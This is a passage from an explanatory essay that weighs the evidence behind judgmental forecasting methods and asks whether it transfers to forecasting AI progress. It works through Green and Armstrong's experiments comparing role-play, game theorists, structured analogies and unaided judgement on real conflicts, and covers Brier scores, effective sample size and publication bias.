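# How good is the evidence comparing judgmental forecasting methods, and does it apply to AI?

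## What a test of forecasting methods measures

Judgmental forecasting means making predictions from people's opinions rather than from a statistical model. Governments and firms use it when they have little data or when the outcome depends on what a few people decide, for example whether a border dispute will become a war or how a rival firm will respond to a price cut. For several decades, researchers have run experiments to find out which ways of collecting and combining opinions give the most accurate forecasts. People now use the same methods to forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), so it matters how strong the evidence from those experiments is and whether it applies to AI.

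In these experiments, researchers choose some questions, have people answer them using different methods, and compare the answers with what happened. They often use disguised past events so they don't have to wait for the outcomes.

### The methods, applied to one question

Suppose a city's bus drivers want a 12 percent raise, the bus company offers 4 percent, and on 1 May the mayor wants to know whether the drivers will strike before 1 June. Someone first has to write down what will count as a strike, including whether a one-day walkout at a single depot is enough. A question's resolution is the ruling on how it came out, made under rules fixed in advance.

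The simplest method is unaided judgement, in which people read about a dispute and choose an answer with no set procedure. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Kesten Green (2002) gave participants a short description of a real conflict and a list of possible decisions, and told them not to confer with anyone or look anything up.

In role-play, which Green later renamed simulated interaction, people act out the dispute. Some play the union's negotiators and others the company's, and they bargain until they reach a decision or run out of time. That decision is the forecast. In *Role Playing*, J. Scott Armstrong (2001) explains how to turn the results of several sessions into a probability. If four out of five end in a strike, the forecast is an 80 percent chance of a strike.

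In the structured analogies method, each expert lists similar past disputes, rates how similar each one is to the bus dispute, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) used a similarity scale from 0 to 10 and took the outcome of each expert's highest-rated case as that expert's forecast. An expert who gave a rail strike an 8 and a peaceful settlement with teachers a 5 would count as forecasting a strike. Green and Armstrong used a rule for this last step because they assumed that experts know useful cases but are unreliable at weighing complicated information.

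A base rate also uses past cases, but it doesn't require experts to judge which one is most similar to the current case. If drivers went on strike in 10 of the last 100 bus disputes, the base rate is 10 percent, and those 100 disputes are the reference class. Trend extrapolation suits quantities. For example, a forecaster can estimate how many working days the city will lose to strikes next year by assuming that the number will keep growing as it has in the past.

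Delphi is a way of running an expert panel that Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey invented at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s for a military problem, according to *The Delphi method*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook. In the mayor's case, 5 to 20 experts would each send a facilitator a probability of a strike, with reasons. The facilitator would send back a summary of the group's answers without names, and the experts could then revise their own. After two or three rounds, the facilitator would average the final probabilities. Anonymity keeps the most senior labour lawyer from swaying the others by rank.

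In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if the drivers strike and nothing if they do not. A price of $0.30 corresponds to a probability of about 30 percent. A trader who thinks a strike is more likely than that has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up.

A prediction poll has no trading. Forecasters state probabilities directly, change them as news comes in, and are scored for accuracy once the question resolves. Combining their forecasts is called aggregation. The simplest method is to take the mean, so forecasts of 40 and 10 percent become 25 percent. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate formula, which gives more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, then pushes the average away from 50 percent. At one of the paper's settings, a raw average of 70 percent becomes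 78 percent.

The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015, gave the name "superforecasters" to the top 2 percent of its forecasters each season. Superforecasters are people rather than a method, so the mayor could put them into a market, a poll or a Delphi panel. If a study finds that superforecasters in a team poll beat the public in a market, that result alone cannot show whether the people or the method made the difference.

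### Two measures of accuracy

Role-play and structured analogies produce a named outcome, and their accuracy is usually measured as the share of forecasts that matched what happened. Green compared that share with chance, the probability of picking the right answer at random from the list. Chance is 17 percent with six options and 33 percent with three. A method that is right 40 percent of the time does more than twice as well as chance on a six-option question, but worse than chance on the mayor's question, which has two options and so a chance rate of 50 percent.

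Chance is a weak baseline, though. If drivers strike in one dispute out of ten, a person who always answers "no strike" will be right 90 percent of the time without knowing anything about the particular dispute. A method that beats a random pick carries some information, but it may carry no more than a table of past cases would.

Counting correct answers also throws away confidence. A forecaster who puts the strike at 51 percent and one who puts it at 99 percent are both right if the drivers walk out. For probabilities, researchers mostly use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

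(f − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives the strike a 70 percent chance. If it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it does not, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. A forecaster who says 50 percent gets 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

The score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect an average score of 0.21 by reporting 70 percent, and a worse 0.30 by reporting 100 percent. If the gap were not squared, the expected scores would be 0.42 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent, so forecasters could improve their expected scores by exaggerating.

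A Brier score is hard to judge on its own. Superforecasters scored 0.086 in early 2026 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI systems as forecasters. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, translates this into the score a person would get by always saying 71 percent for events that happened and 29 percent for events that did not. The translation makes the score easier to understand, but whether it is good still depends on how hard the questions are. If events happen one time in ten, a person who always says 10 percent will average 0.09 with no skill beyond knowing the base rate, but 0.09 would be extraordinary on questions that really are toss-ups.

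Brier scores can also mislead because they are reported on two scales. Glenn Brier's original version, from 1950, adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer and runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, the 70 percent forecast of a strike that happens scores 0.09 for "strike" and another 0.09 for "no strike", or 0.18 in all. The Good Judgment Project used this version. Its superforecasters, working in team polls, scored 0.156 in the final season, which looks almost twice as bad as the 0.086 on ForecastBench. Halving it, as is valid for yes-or-no questions, gives 0.078, slightly better than 0.086. Even that comparison is weak, because the two groups answered different questions and ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty. Brier scores rank forecasters properly only when everyone answers the same questions and is scored on the same scale.

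### Better than a rival, or good enough to use

Most of the experiments test whether one method is more accurate than another. Someone deciding whether to act on a forecast needs to know whether either method is accurate enough, and the better method can still fall short. One of the eight real conflicts that Green and Armstrong used was a hostile takeover bid in telecommunications, with four possible outcomes. Structured analogies beat unaided judgement on it, with 8 percent of forecasts correct against none, but a random pick would have been right 25 percent of the time.

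How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. If hiring replacement coaches costs the city $50,000 and a strike without them would cost $500,000, the mayor should hire them whenever the chance of a strike is above 10 percent. Forecasts of 30 percent and 60 percent would then lead to the same action, even though their Brier scores would differ. Forecasts with similar Brier scores can also lead to different actions. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) scored the methods for usefulness as well as accuracy, because a forecast can be useful without being strictly accurate. The methods ranked in the same order on both measures.

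### Why events count for more than forecasts

Forecasting studies tend to emphasize how many forecasts or forecasters they had, but a large crowd cannot make up for a small number of events. Green's 2002 comparison collected 464 forecasts about six conflicts. The first big experiment comparing prediction markets with prediction polls, reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, had more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Pavel Atanasov, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, says participants made about half a million predictions. The researchers assigned people to the two methods at random, which is the right way to make sure that a difference comes from the method and not from who used it.

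Forecasts about one event tend to be right or wrong together. If the bus drivers' union has a secret strike fund, nearly everybody who thought a strike unlikely will be wrong, and we learn almost nothing from the five-hundredth mistaken forecast that we didn't learn from the fiftieth. The same problem occurs on a small scale in a single role-play. Armstrong notes that a session with two parties yields two forecasts, one from each side, and that they are highly correlated because both sides are reporting the same negotiation.

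Medical researchers have long had to deal with the same difficulty, since patients of one doctor resemble each other, and their correction works for forecasts. With n forecasts in all, m forecasts per event, and a correlation r between forecasts about the same event, the effective sample is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would give as much information as the correlated forecasts in a test. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, calculate it for a trial with four doctors and 32 patients each. The correlation between patients of the same doctor is only 0.017, but the 128 patients give as much information as 84 independent patients would.

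Forecasts about one event probably have far more in common than patients do. Suppose a study collects 50 forecasts on each of 8 events, 400 in all, and r is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.5, or 25.5, so the effective sample is about 16. Collecting 100 forecasts on each of the same 8 events would leave the effective sample at about 16, while collecting 50 on each of 16 events would raise it to about 31. However many forecasts there are per event, the effective sample can't exceed the number of events divided by r, and when r is 1 it equals the number of events.

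Testing both methods on the same events reduces this problem, because a hard event makes both do worse and its difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the test, gives an extreme example in which one AI model beats another by the same margin on every question. A paired test will then detect the difference, however small it is. Real margins vary from event to event, and measuring that variation requires more events.

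The events must also be independent, meaning that their outcomes do not largely depend on the same cause. "Will the drivers strike before 1 June?" and "Will the city's buses run on 31 May?" are nearly the same question. The ForecastBench researchers acknowledge that their tests treat all questions as independent and so may overstate confidence in the results, though they find the variety of their topics somewhat reassuring. *Time preference effects in forecasting*, a 2026 study of the forecasting website Metaculus, is more worrying because it treats 215,581 forecasts as independent observations. As a check, the researchers kept only each person's first forecast on each event, which left 56,081. This removes repeated forecasts by the same person, but the data still include forecasts of the same event by many different people.

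Most studies have too few events to compare forecasters reliably. In *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the difference between two forecasters reaches statistical significance less than half the time with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, even though the calculation assumes that the questions are uncorrelated.

### Bias and transfer

Larger samples don't correct for publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than studies without them. This bias is best measured in medicine. The 2009 Cochrane review *Publication bias in clinical trials due to statistical significance* estimates that if 41 percent of trials with negative findings are published, about 73 percent of those with positive findings are.

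Allegiance is a researcher's prior commitment to one of the methods being compared. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) found that studies of tools for predicting which offenders will be violent reported about twice the predictive accuracy when the tool's own designers ran them as when independent researchers did. People may become attached to a method because it works, so this difference need not be bias. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues examine that possibility for psychotherapy, where the researchers' favourite treatment also tends to come out ahead, in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*

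The choice of events can also bias a comparison. Armstrong warns that researchers who test methods on past conflicts may pick the interesting ones, whose outcomes would surprise an expert. Unaided judgement does worse on such conflicts, which makes other methods look better by comparison.

Transfer is whether a result found on one kind of question holds on another. Role-play is a small example of how it can fail. Armstrong recommends the method for conflicts between two parties, but also reports a case with many. From 1908, students at Washington and Lee University staged mock conventions to predict whom a US political party would nominate for president. On the 12 occasions when opinion polls were also available, the mock conventions and the polls were each right eight times. A pay dispute has two sides and many precedents, whereas a question about when an AI system will first manage some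 task often has no opposing sides to role-play and sometimes has no precedent.

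## Role-play tested on real conflicts

Armstrong's advice to role-play two-sided conflicts is based mostly on experiments that he and Green ran, and the gains they report are unusually large. In Knowledge at Wharton, a business journal, Armstrong said he had worked in forecasting since 1960 and had never seen a method that improved so much on the alternatives.

Green's 2002 experiment grew out of a question about game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had role-played how their competitors would behave in a new market. They ignored the result because it clashed with their expectations, then tried game theory and found it unhelpful. The role-play turned out to be right. Green looked for studies comparing game theorists' forecasts of real conflicts with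 forecasts from a reasonable alternative and found none. He also e-mailed game theorists at 474 addresses to ask for evidence, and nobody sent him anything substantive.

### The six conflicts

Green wanted real conflicts between a few decision makers with much at stake, which participants were unlikely to recognise. He also wanted the conflicts to involve different kinds of parties and decisions. He took four from Armstrong's earlier experiments and wrote up two himself.

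In Artists' Protest, Dutch artists staged a sit-in at a major museum to win state support for artists who could not sell their work, and the government gave in. Distribution Channel was about a 1961 plan by the appliance maker Philco to sell through a supermarket chain, which accepted. In 55% Pay Plan, American football players demanded 55 percent of their clubs' gross revenue and went on strike for most of the 1982 season. In Panalba Drug Policy, US regulators wanted the drug company Upjohn to stop selling one of its products, but its board kept selling it and fought the ban. Zenith Investment came from a television documentary about British Steel, whose managers could buy two new plants, one or none, and bought two. In Nurses Dispute, striking nurses and their management reached a pay agreement after a government agency appointed a mediator.

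The writer of such a description can unintentionally steer the reader, especially if the writer knows how the conflict ended. Armstrong wrote four of Green's descriptions and Green wrote two, though Green calls the writers neutral but informed observers. Armstrong also made up details for the Panalba case, by his own account to make its extreme nature obvious. Green had the two descriptions he wrote checked. A professor who had worked at British Steel considered one accurate, and a negotiator in the nurses' dispute considered the other accurate.

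The pay plan is the least open to hindsight of the six conflicts. Armstrong based the description on press reports from February 1982, before negotiations had begun, and he published his forecast of a strike in the Philadelphia Inquirer that July, well before the players walked out. The list of possible decisions for the nurses' dispute was also ready before that conflict ended. The lists for the other four were written after the conflicts had ended.

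### What each group did

The 290 people who used unaided judgement were mostly students with no special knowledge of the conflicts. In some of Armstrong's sessions, participants discussed the case in pairs before choosing a decision.

The 933 role-players were also mostly students. Each person read one role, adopted it, and only then read about the conflict. In the nurses' dispute, a group consisted of two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They introduced themselves in character and arranged their own meetings. If the two sides had not settled within 30 minutes, they had to call in the mediator, a rule modeled on a new employment law. When the bargaining ended, each player marked the option that matched the group's decision. If the group had not reached one, players marked the decision they thought it would have reached.

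Armstrong's sessions were simpler. Two people usually played each side, and they prepared for 20 minutes before meeting their opponents at a conference table. The same people also forecast a different conflict without role-play, and Armstrong assigned the conflicts to the two methods at random. His comparison of role-play with unaided judgement is therefore stronger than any comparison involving the game theorists, who were a separate group of volunteers. In the Panalba sessions, participants played seven members of Upjohn's board, and nobody played the regulators or the patients.

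To find game theorists, Green e-mailed 558 people, most of them members of the Game Theory Society. Twenty-one people returned forecasts, and nine of them skipped at least one conflict. The forecasters were asked not to confer and spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

A forecast counted as correct if it matched the decision the parties made. This rule can be harsh. On the pay plan, 88 percent of the game theorists forecast a strike, but they split evenly between a short, a medium and a long one, so only 29 percent were correct. Green also tried a looser scoring system that gave partial credit when the most popular forecast was close to the actual decision. Out of a maximum of 12 points, role-play scored 10.5 and the game theorists scored 2.

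Armstrong's 2001 chapter on role-play raises a doubt about this comparison, because it describes the 60 percent as role-plays that "led to a strike", without saying how long the strike lasted. If he meant a strike of any length, the game theorists did better than the role-players. He probably meant a long strike. Raters Green recruited for his 2005 study scored every option for usefulness, and role-play beat the game theorists on this conflict too. That would be hard to explain if 40 percent of the role-plays had ended without a strike.

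All 99 of the game theorists' forecasts were new in 2002, but 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts and 147 of the 207 unaided forecasts came from research by Armstrong and his colleagues. So on four of the six conflicts, Green compared game theorists who answered by e-mail with students, most of whom had taken part in experiments more than a decade earlier.

### The results

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

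| Conflict | Role-play | Game theorists | Unaided judgement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest | 29 (14) | 6 (18) | 5 (39) | 17 |
| Distribution Channel | 75 (12) | 31 (13) | 5 (42) | 33 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 60 (10) | 29 (17) | 27 (15) | 25 |
| Zenith Investment | 59 (17) | 22 (18) | 29 (21) | 33 |
| Panalba Drug Policy | 76 (83) | 84 (19) | 34 (68) | 20 |
| Nurses Dispute | 82 (22) | 50 (14) | 68 (22) | 33 |
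| Average of the six | 64 (158) | 37 (99) | 28 (207) | 27 |

The averages give each conflict equal weight. Role-play beat chance and unaided judgement on every conflict, and it beat the game theorists on all but Panalba. Most role-plays of a particular conflict could still be wrong. Only 29 percent of the role-plays of the artists' sit-in ended with the government giving in, as it actually did, although nearly all ended in that decision or something close to it.

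Green pooled the forecasts to test the difference in accuracy between role-players and game theorists. Role-players were right in 110 of 158 forecasts, and game theorists in 37 of 99. If the two methods were equally accurate and every forecast were independent, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments (p < 0.001).

The forecasts are not independent, though. More than half of the role-play forecasts (83 of 158) answer the same question about what Upjohn's board did. A fairer test would treat each conflict as one observation, which leaves only six.

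The simplest such test is the sign test, which ignores the size of each win. Role-play beat the game theorists on five of the six conflicts. If the methods were equally good, each conflict would be like a fair coin toss, and six tosses would split 5 to 1 or more, in either direction, 14 times in 64 (p = 0.22). This is weak evidence.

A paired t-test also uses the size of the wins. Subtracting the game theorists' percentage from the role-players' on each conflict gives gaps of 23, 44, 31, 37, −8 and 32 points. Their mean is 26.5 points and their standard deviation is 18.3, so

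t = 26.5 / (18.3 / √6) = 3.55

With six conflicts, this gives a p-value of about 0.016. The t-test assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve, and six numbers are too few to check that. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) used the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the gaps by size and does not need that assumption. It reported p = 0.03, but this counts only results that favour role-play. Counting results in either direction, as the other two tests do, doubles it to 0.06.

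Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six conflicts, by an average of 35.5 points. The sign test gives p = 0.03, the lowest possible with six conflicts. However, Armstrong had already found that role-play beat unaided judgement on four of these conflicts before Green chose them, so only Zenith and the nurses' dispute were new tests of that comparison.

### What Panalba did to the average

Almost all of the game theorists' 9-point lead over unaided judgement came from one conflict, Panalba, which they predicted correctly 84 percent of the time. On the other five they averaged 28 percent, against 27 percent for unaided judgement and 28 percent for chance. A paired t-test on the six conflicts gives a p-value of about 0.4, whereas Green's pooled test found the lead statistically significant (p = 0.04).

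One plausible reason game theorists did well on this case is that Upjohn's board would never meet the patients whose interests it was weighing against its own profits. Green cites the economist Herbert Gintis, who argues that people calculate their own interest in anonymous markets, as economic theory assumes, but often don't when they deal with each other face to face. In the other five conflicts, the parties had to deal with one another.

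Armstrong, who suggested the name "simulated interaction", argued in his commentary that Panalba should be left out because its role-play included no interaction between opposing parties. He had separated it from the other cases in his earlier chapter, so he did not invent the distinction to suit Green's results. Still, dropping Panalba removes the only conflict on which the game theorists beat role-play. Role-play averages 61 percent on the remaining five. When Armstrong dropped each of those five in turn, role-play's average stayed between 56 and 69 percent and the game theorists' between 22 and 33.

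### The commentators' objections

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published Green's article with several commentaries. Armstrong's was the most favourable, but he was not a detached judge. He had supplied three quarters of the role-play forecasts. He had also expected reviewers to reject a paper that challenged existing beliefs, so he got the editor's permission to tell Green that it would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns.

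Armstrong thought that the design favoured the game theorists, if anyone. They had volunteered, could take as long as they liked, and knew that Green would publish their names, while many of the students took part only because they were in a class the researchers visited. He also checked whether the set of conflicts was biased towards ones that are hard to judge without help, a problem he had warned other researchers about. He found no sign of this, since role-play reduced the error of unaided judgement by 48 percent on the three easiest conflicts and by 50 percent on the three hardest, but six conflicts are too few to show much.

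Other commentators were less convinced. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of George Wright's commentary, Gary Bolton objected that people need game theory to design a good role-play. That may be true of some role-plays, and game theory might then deserve some of the credit, but it is no reason to expect role-play forecasts to be less accurate than Green found.

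Wright questioned whether game theorists should count as experts on one-off conflicts. He and Fergus Bolger had reviewed 20 studies of expert judgement and found that experts did well in six and badly in nine, with unclear results in five. They concluded that experts do well when a task lies within their professional experience and gives them a chance to learn from it. Green's figures fit this explanation, since game theorists with more than ten years' experience were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those with fewer than five. Wright suggested that any advantage game theorists might have over students could come from being older and having lived through more conflicts.

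Green and Armstrong later compared students with experts on conflicts. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* reports that 106 forecasts by experts using unaided judgement were little better than 169 by novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. This answers the complaint that role-play looked good only because Green compared it with uninformed students.

The objection that the game theorists may not have used game theory is harder to answer. Green asked them how they had reached each forecast, and five economics students rated the answers from 0 to 10. The answers averaged 2.6 for evidence of game-theory knowledge and 2.2 for applying it. Forecasts rated 3 or more for knowledge were right 48 percent of the time, against 33 percent for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Green had defined game theory as whatever game theorists do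 when faced with a practical forecasting problem, and he conceded in 2005 that formal game-theoretic models had not been tested. His results are therefore better evidence about whom to ask for a forecast than about the theory.

Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict*, maintaining that none of the objections undermined his conclusion. He argued that if game theory cannot forecast, its other uses may be ill founded too. He invited supporters of game theory to repeat the experiment and said forecasts for more conflicts would justify greater confidence.

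### Three more conflicts

Green collected those forecasts himself. Two of the commentaries had suggested that game theorists might do better on some kinds of conflict than on others. So for *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green looked up the kinds of real conflict that game theorists had tried to predict in print and found three new cases of the same kinds.

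Personal Grievance was a pay dispute between a long-serving employee of a New Zealand students' association and her new manager. In Telco Takeover, the American telephone company Alltel tried to buy its smaller rival CenturyTel in 2001. Water Dispute was the 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over a dam on the Euphrates, which ended when Syria agreed to release more water. Ten game theorists took part, eight of them from the first experiment. Bolton, who had criticised the first study, was among the forecasters.

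| Conflict | Role-play | Game theorists | Unaided judgement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Grievance | 60 (10) | 43 (7) | 35 (31) | 25 |
| Telco Takeover | 40 (10) | 0 (7) | 29 (34) | 25 |
| Water Dispute | 90 (10) | 75 (8) | 51 (35) | 33 |
| Average of all eight | 62 (105) | 31 (101) | 31 (354) | 28 |

The average covers these three conflicts and the five from 2002 other than Panalba. It also includes unaided forecasts that Green and Armstrong had collected after 2002, and it gives half credit to forecasters who chose an "either of the above" option in Distribution Channel. The 2004 working paper reported 32 percent for unaided judgement, one point more than the published article. Without Panalba, the game theorists were no longer more accurate than students using unaided judgement, even though Green had chosen the new cases to suit game theorists.

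Role-play beat the game theorists on all eight conflicts. Green reports a one-sided p-value of 0.004, and the two-sided value is 0.008. Putting Panalba back would make it eight wins out of nine, with a two-sided p-value of 0.04 on a sign test. With or without Panalba, the evidence is clearly stronger than it was in 2002.

In the 2005 figures, role-play's lead over unaided judgement averages 44 percentage points on the three conflicts that Armstrong had already tested with interaction between the parties, and 23 points on the five that Green added. Role-play did better on all five of the added conflicts, but the smaller number is probably the better guide to how much it would help with a new conflict. Armstrong's cases may simply have been harder for unaided judgement, which was right 11 percent of the time on them and 43 percent of the time on Green's.

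The correct option was not always clear. In Personal Grievance, two or even three of the four options could reasonably be read as partly right. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, where 10 meant it matched what had happened. In three of the eight conflicts, no option got a typical rating of 10. Role-play still did better on this looser measure, averaging 6.6, against 4.3 for the game theorists and 4.1 for options picked at random.

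Role-play forecasts improve when several sessions are combined. The most common role-play outcome was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, all except the artists' sit-in, while the game theorists' most common forecast was correct for three. However, role-play takes many people: the 105 forecasts required 492 participants, according to Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003). In 2002 he estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, with most of the cost going to writing the description.

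Green acknowledged that eight conflicts are a small sample, particularly when the findings contradict what most people expect. He had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate the methods would be, and their median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-play by novices. He also wrote that he might have picked conflicts unsuited to game theory by choosing ones with plenty of available information.

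### Thinking about the roles

If role-play works by making people see a conflict from both sides, a forecaster might get the same benefit much more cheaply by imagining each side's position. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, later suggested predicting an opponent's decisions this way. Armstrong writes that people in business and in the US intelligence community told him and Green that they already did this.

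In an early test of the idea, Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people descriptions of the roles in the Distribution Channel and Artists' Protest cases and asked them to discuss each case from the decision makers' perspective before forecasting. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of pairs who had no information about the roles.

*Role Thinking*, which Green and Armstrong published in 2011, reports a larger test on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they treated as experts, and 103 second-year students, the novices, to think about how each party would see the situation and then forecast its decision. The experts were right 31 percent of the time and the novices 33 percent, compared with 28 percent by chance. Groups of novices who role-played the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time.

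The two tests suggest that the benefit of role-play comes from the interaction. A forecaster who imagines a negotiation has to guess how each side will respond to the other's last move, and errors build up with each guess. In a role-play, the other side actually responds. This explanation is reasonable, but the tests show only that imagining the roles is not enough. They do not show which part of the role-play produces the benefit, which could be the bargaining itself, the pressure to agree on a decision, or the players' attachment to their side.

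### Tests by other researchers

All the comparisons so far come from Green, Armstrong or people working with them. In 2005, Green wrote that he could find no research besides his own and Armstrong's that compared how accurately reasonable alternative methods forecast decisions in conflicts. No independent team appears to have published such a test of role-play since.

The closest thing to an independent replication is a 1991 study by Arthur Brief, Janet Dukerich and Lucinda Doran, who used the Panalba case to research how managers resolve ethical dilemmas. By Armstrong's account, they asked 44 people to imagine that they were board members sending in a vote for a meeting they could not attend, and 39 percent voted to take the drug off the market. When participants played the board together, none of the boards did so. This matched Armstrong's own role-plays in 12 countries, where none of the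 83 boards had withdrawn the drug, and the 1991 researchers had no forecasting method to defend. But their study covers only one conflict, which Green later removed from his comparison because the opposing parties never met.

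## Structured analogies tested on the same conflicts

Structured analogies would be more practical than role-play if it were nearly as accurate, because it needs only a few experts and someone to process their answers, while role-play needs a large group of people for every conflict. Green and Armstrong (2007) tested structured analogies on the eight conflicts from Green's last comparison with game theorists.

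### The procedure, applied to one takeover bid

For example, participants read a disguised description of Alltel's bid for CenturyTel, in which a company called Expander wants to buy one called Localville. They chose between four outcomes: the bid fails completely, Expander buys only Localville's mobile operation, the takeover succeeds at about the offer price of $43 a share, or it succeeds at a substantially higher price.

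Suppose an expert on mergers returned this list, in which all three cases are invented:

| Similar case | Source | Similarity | Matching outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable company that gave in when the bidder raised its offer | Worked on the deal | 8 | Succeeds at a higher price |
| Regional bank that fought off a larger rival | Newspapers | 7 | Fails completely |
| Brewery whose founding family refused to sell | Newspapers | 6 | Fails completely |

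The administrator uses only the case with the highest rating, the cable company, ignores the other two, and records "succeeds at a higher price" as the expert's forecast. If the administrator had added up the ratings instead, the forecast would have been failure, by 13 points to 8, so the forecast depends on the administrator's rule as well as on what the expert remembers.

Alltel bought only CenturyTel's mobile business, so both rules would have given the wrong answer. The method only lets experts forecast outcomes they remember from other cases, and few people are likely to remember a hostile bidder that settled for one division. This may be why only 8 percent of the real structured-analogies forecasts for this conflict were correct.

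### Results on the eight conflicts

Across all eight conflicts, experts using structured analogies made correct forecasts 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts using unaided judgement and 28 percent for chance. Students who role-played the same conflicts had been right 62 percent of the time.

Green's doctoral thesis, which reported an earlier stage of the research, shows that the experiment was small. Forty-one experts made 60 forecasts on their own using structured analogies, of which 45 percent were correct, and 96 using unaided judgement, of which about a third were correct. These forecasts were not independent, since the experts made nearly four each and all were about the same eight conflicts. Even if all 156 had been independent, a gap that large would have arisen by chance about one time in seven.

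Green and Armstrong also found that collaboration did not help. The thesis mentions only seven experts who made all their forecasts with others, so the experiment could probably have detected only a very large benefit.

### Whether expertise helps without a method

The 32 percent for unaided experts comes from the companion study in which Green and Armstrong compared experts with students. They e-mailed the conflicts to specialists in conflict management, forecasting or the relevant field, such as industrial relations for labour disputes. The experts chose which conflicts to answer and could take as long as they liked. The students sat in lecture theatres and were paid $20 if they answered every conflict they were given.

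The students were right 29 percent of the time, three percentage points less than the experts. People Green and Armstrong surveyed beforehand expected experts to be right 45 percent of the time and students 30 percent. The experts' lead over chance was also small enough to be luck (one-sided p = 0.30).

More experienced experts did no better. Those with less than five years' experience in conflict management got 36 percent of their 57 forecasts right, while the rest got 29 percent of their 48 right.

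The more confident forecasts were not more accurate either. According to *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, the 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and the 35 low-confidence ones 41 percent. A gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five, even if the forecasts were independent, so it does not show that confidence makes experts less accurate. Green and Armstrong also measured confidence indirectly, by asking the experts how likely they would have been to change their forecasts if they had spent more time on them. An expert who considered a conflict a toss-up might also see no point in thinking longer, and so be counted as confident.

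In another experiment in the companion study, Green and Armstrong randomly divided 52 students into two groups. One group picked the most likely decision in each conflict. The other imagined 100 similar situations and estimated how many would end in each decision. Both groups were right 33 percent of the time, so imagining similar conflicts without having to name real ones did not improve accuracy, just as imagining the roles without acting them out had helped little. If the structured analogies method works, the benefit probably comes from what experts know about actual cases.

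### How much the 60 percent can bear

In the 2007 study, a subgroup of experts who thought of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one got 60 percent of their forecasts right. That would make a few well-chosen experts about as accurate as a large number of role-players.

The study's abstract does not include the number of forecasts behind the 60 percent, but the subgroup was probably small, because many experts struggle to recall even one analogy. If it contained 20 forecasts, 12 of them correct, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 39 to 78 percent, and the 46 percent for all structured-analogies forecasts is well inside that range. The interval would be even wider if it accounted for several forecasts being about the same conflict.

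It also matters whether Green and Armstrong chose the two conditions before they saw the results. Researchers who know how many analogies each expert listed, how similar they were and where they came from can divide the forecasts in many ways, and one of the subgroups will probably look good by luck. In the abstract of his 2003 thesis, Green mentioned no such subgroup and reported that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy. Direct experience of one similar case is narrower than expertise, so the two findings are compatible. But the later finding would be more convincing if Green and Armstrong had announced the conditions in advance and tested them on new conflicts.

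The press release gives a rough idea of how much each condition contributed. It reports that role-play reduced forecast error by 47 percent, which matches a fall in wrong forecasts from the 72 percent expected by chance to 38 percent. It also reports a 39 percent reduction for experts who thought of at least two analogies. If that figure uses the same baseline, those experts were right about 56 percent of the time, and requiring direct experience as well raised accuracy by only about four percentage points.

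The most serious problem is that the subgroup may have had easier conflicts. Experts probably recall pay disputes more easily than sit-ins by artists, and unaided experts were right 73 percent of the time on the nurses' dispute, compared with 10 percent on the artists' protest. If two thirds of the subgroup's forecasts were about the nurses and the rest about the steel investment, where unaided experts were right 36 percent of the time, experts would have scored about 61 percent without analogies. The real mix was probably less lopsided, but a fair test would compare the subgroup with unaided experts forecasting the same conflicts in the same proportions.

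In the companion study, experts who reported little experience of similar conflicts were as accurate as those who reported a lot. This counts against another objection, that people with direct experience of a similar case are just better forecasters. So the 60 percent result suggests a reasonable hypothesis about when the method works best, but the 46 percent is a better guide to how accurate it will be with whichever experts are available.

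### Two government schemes

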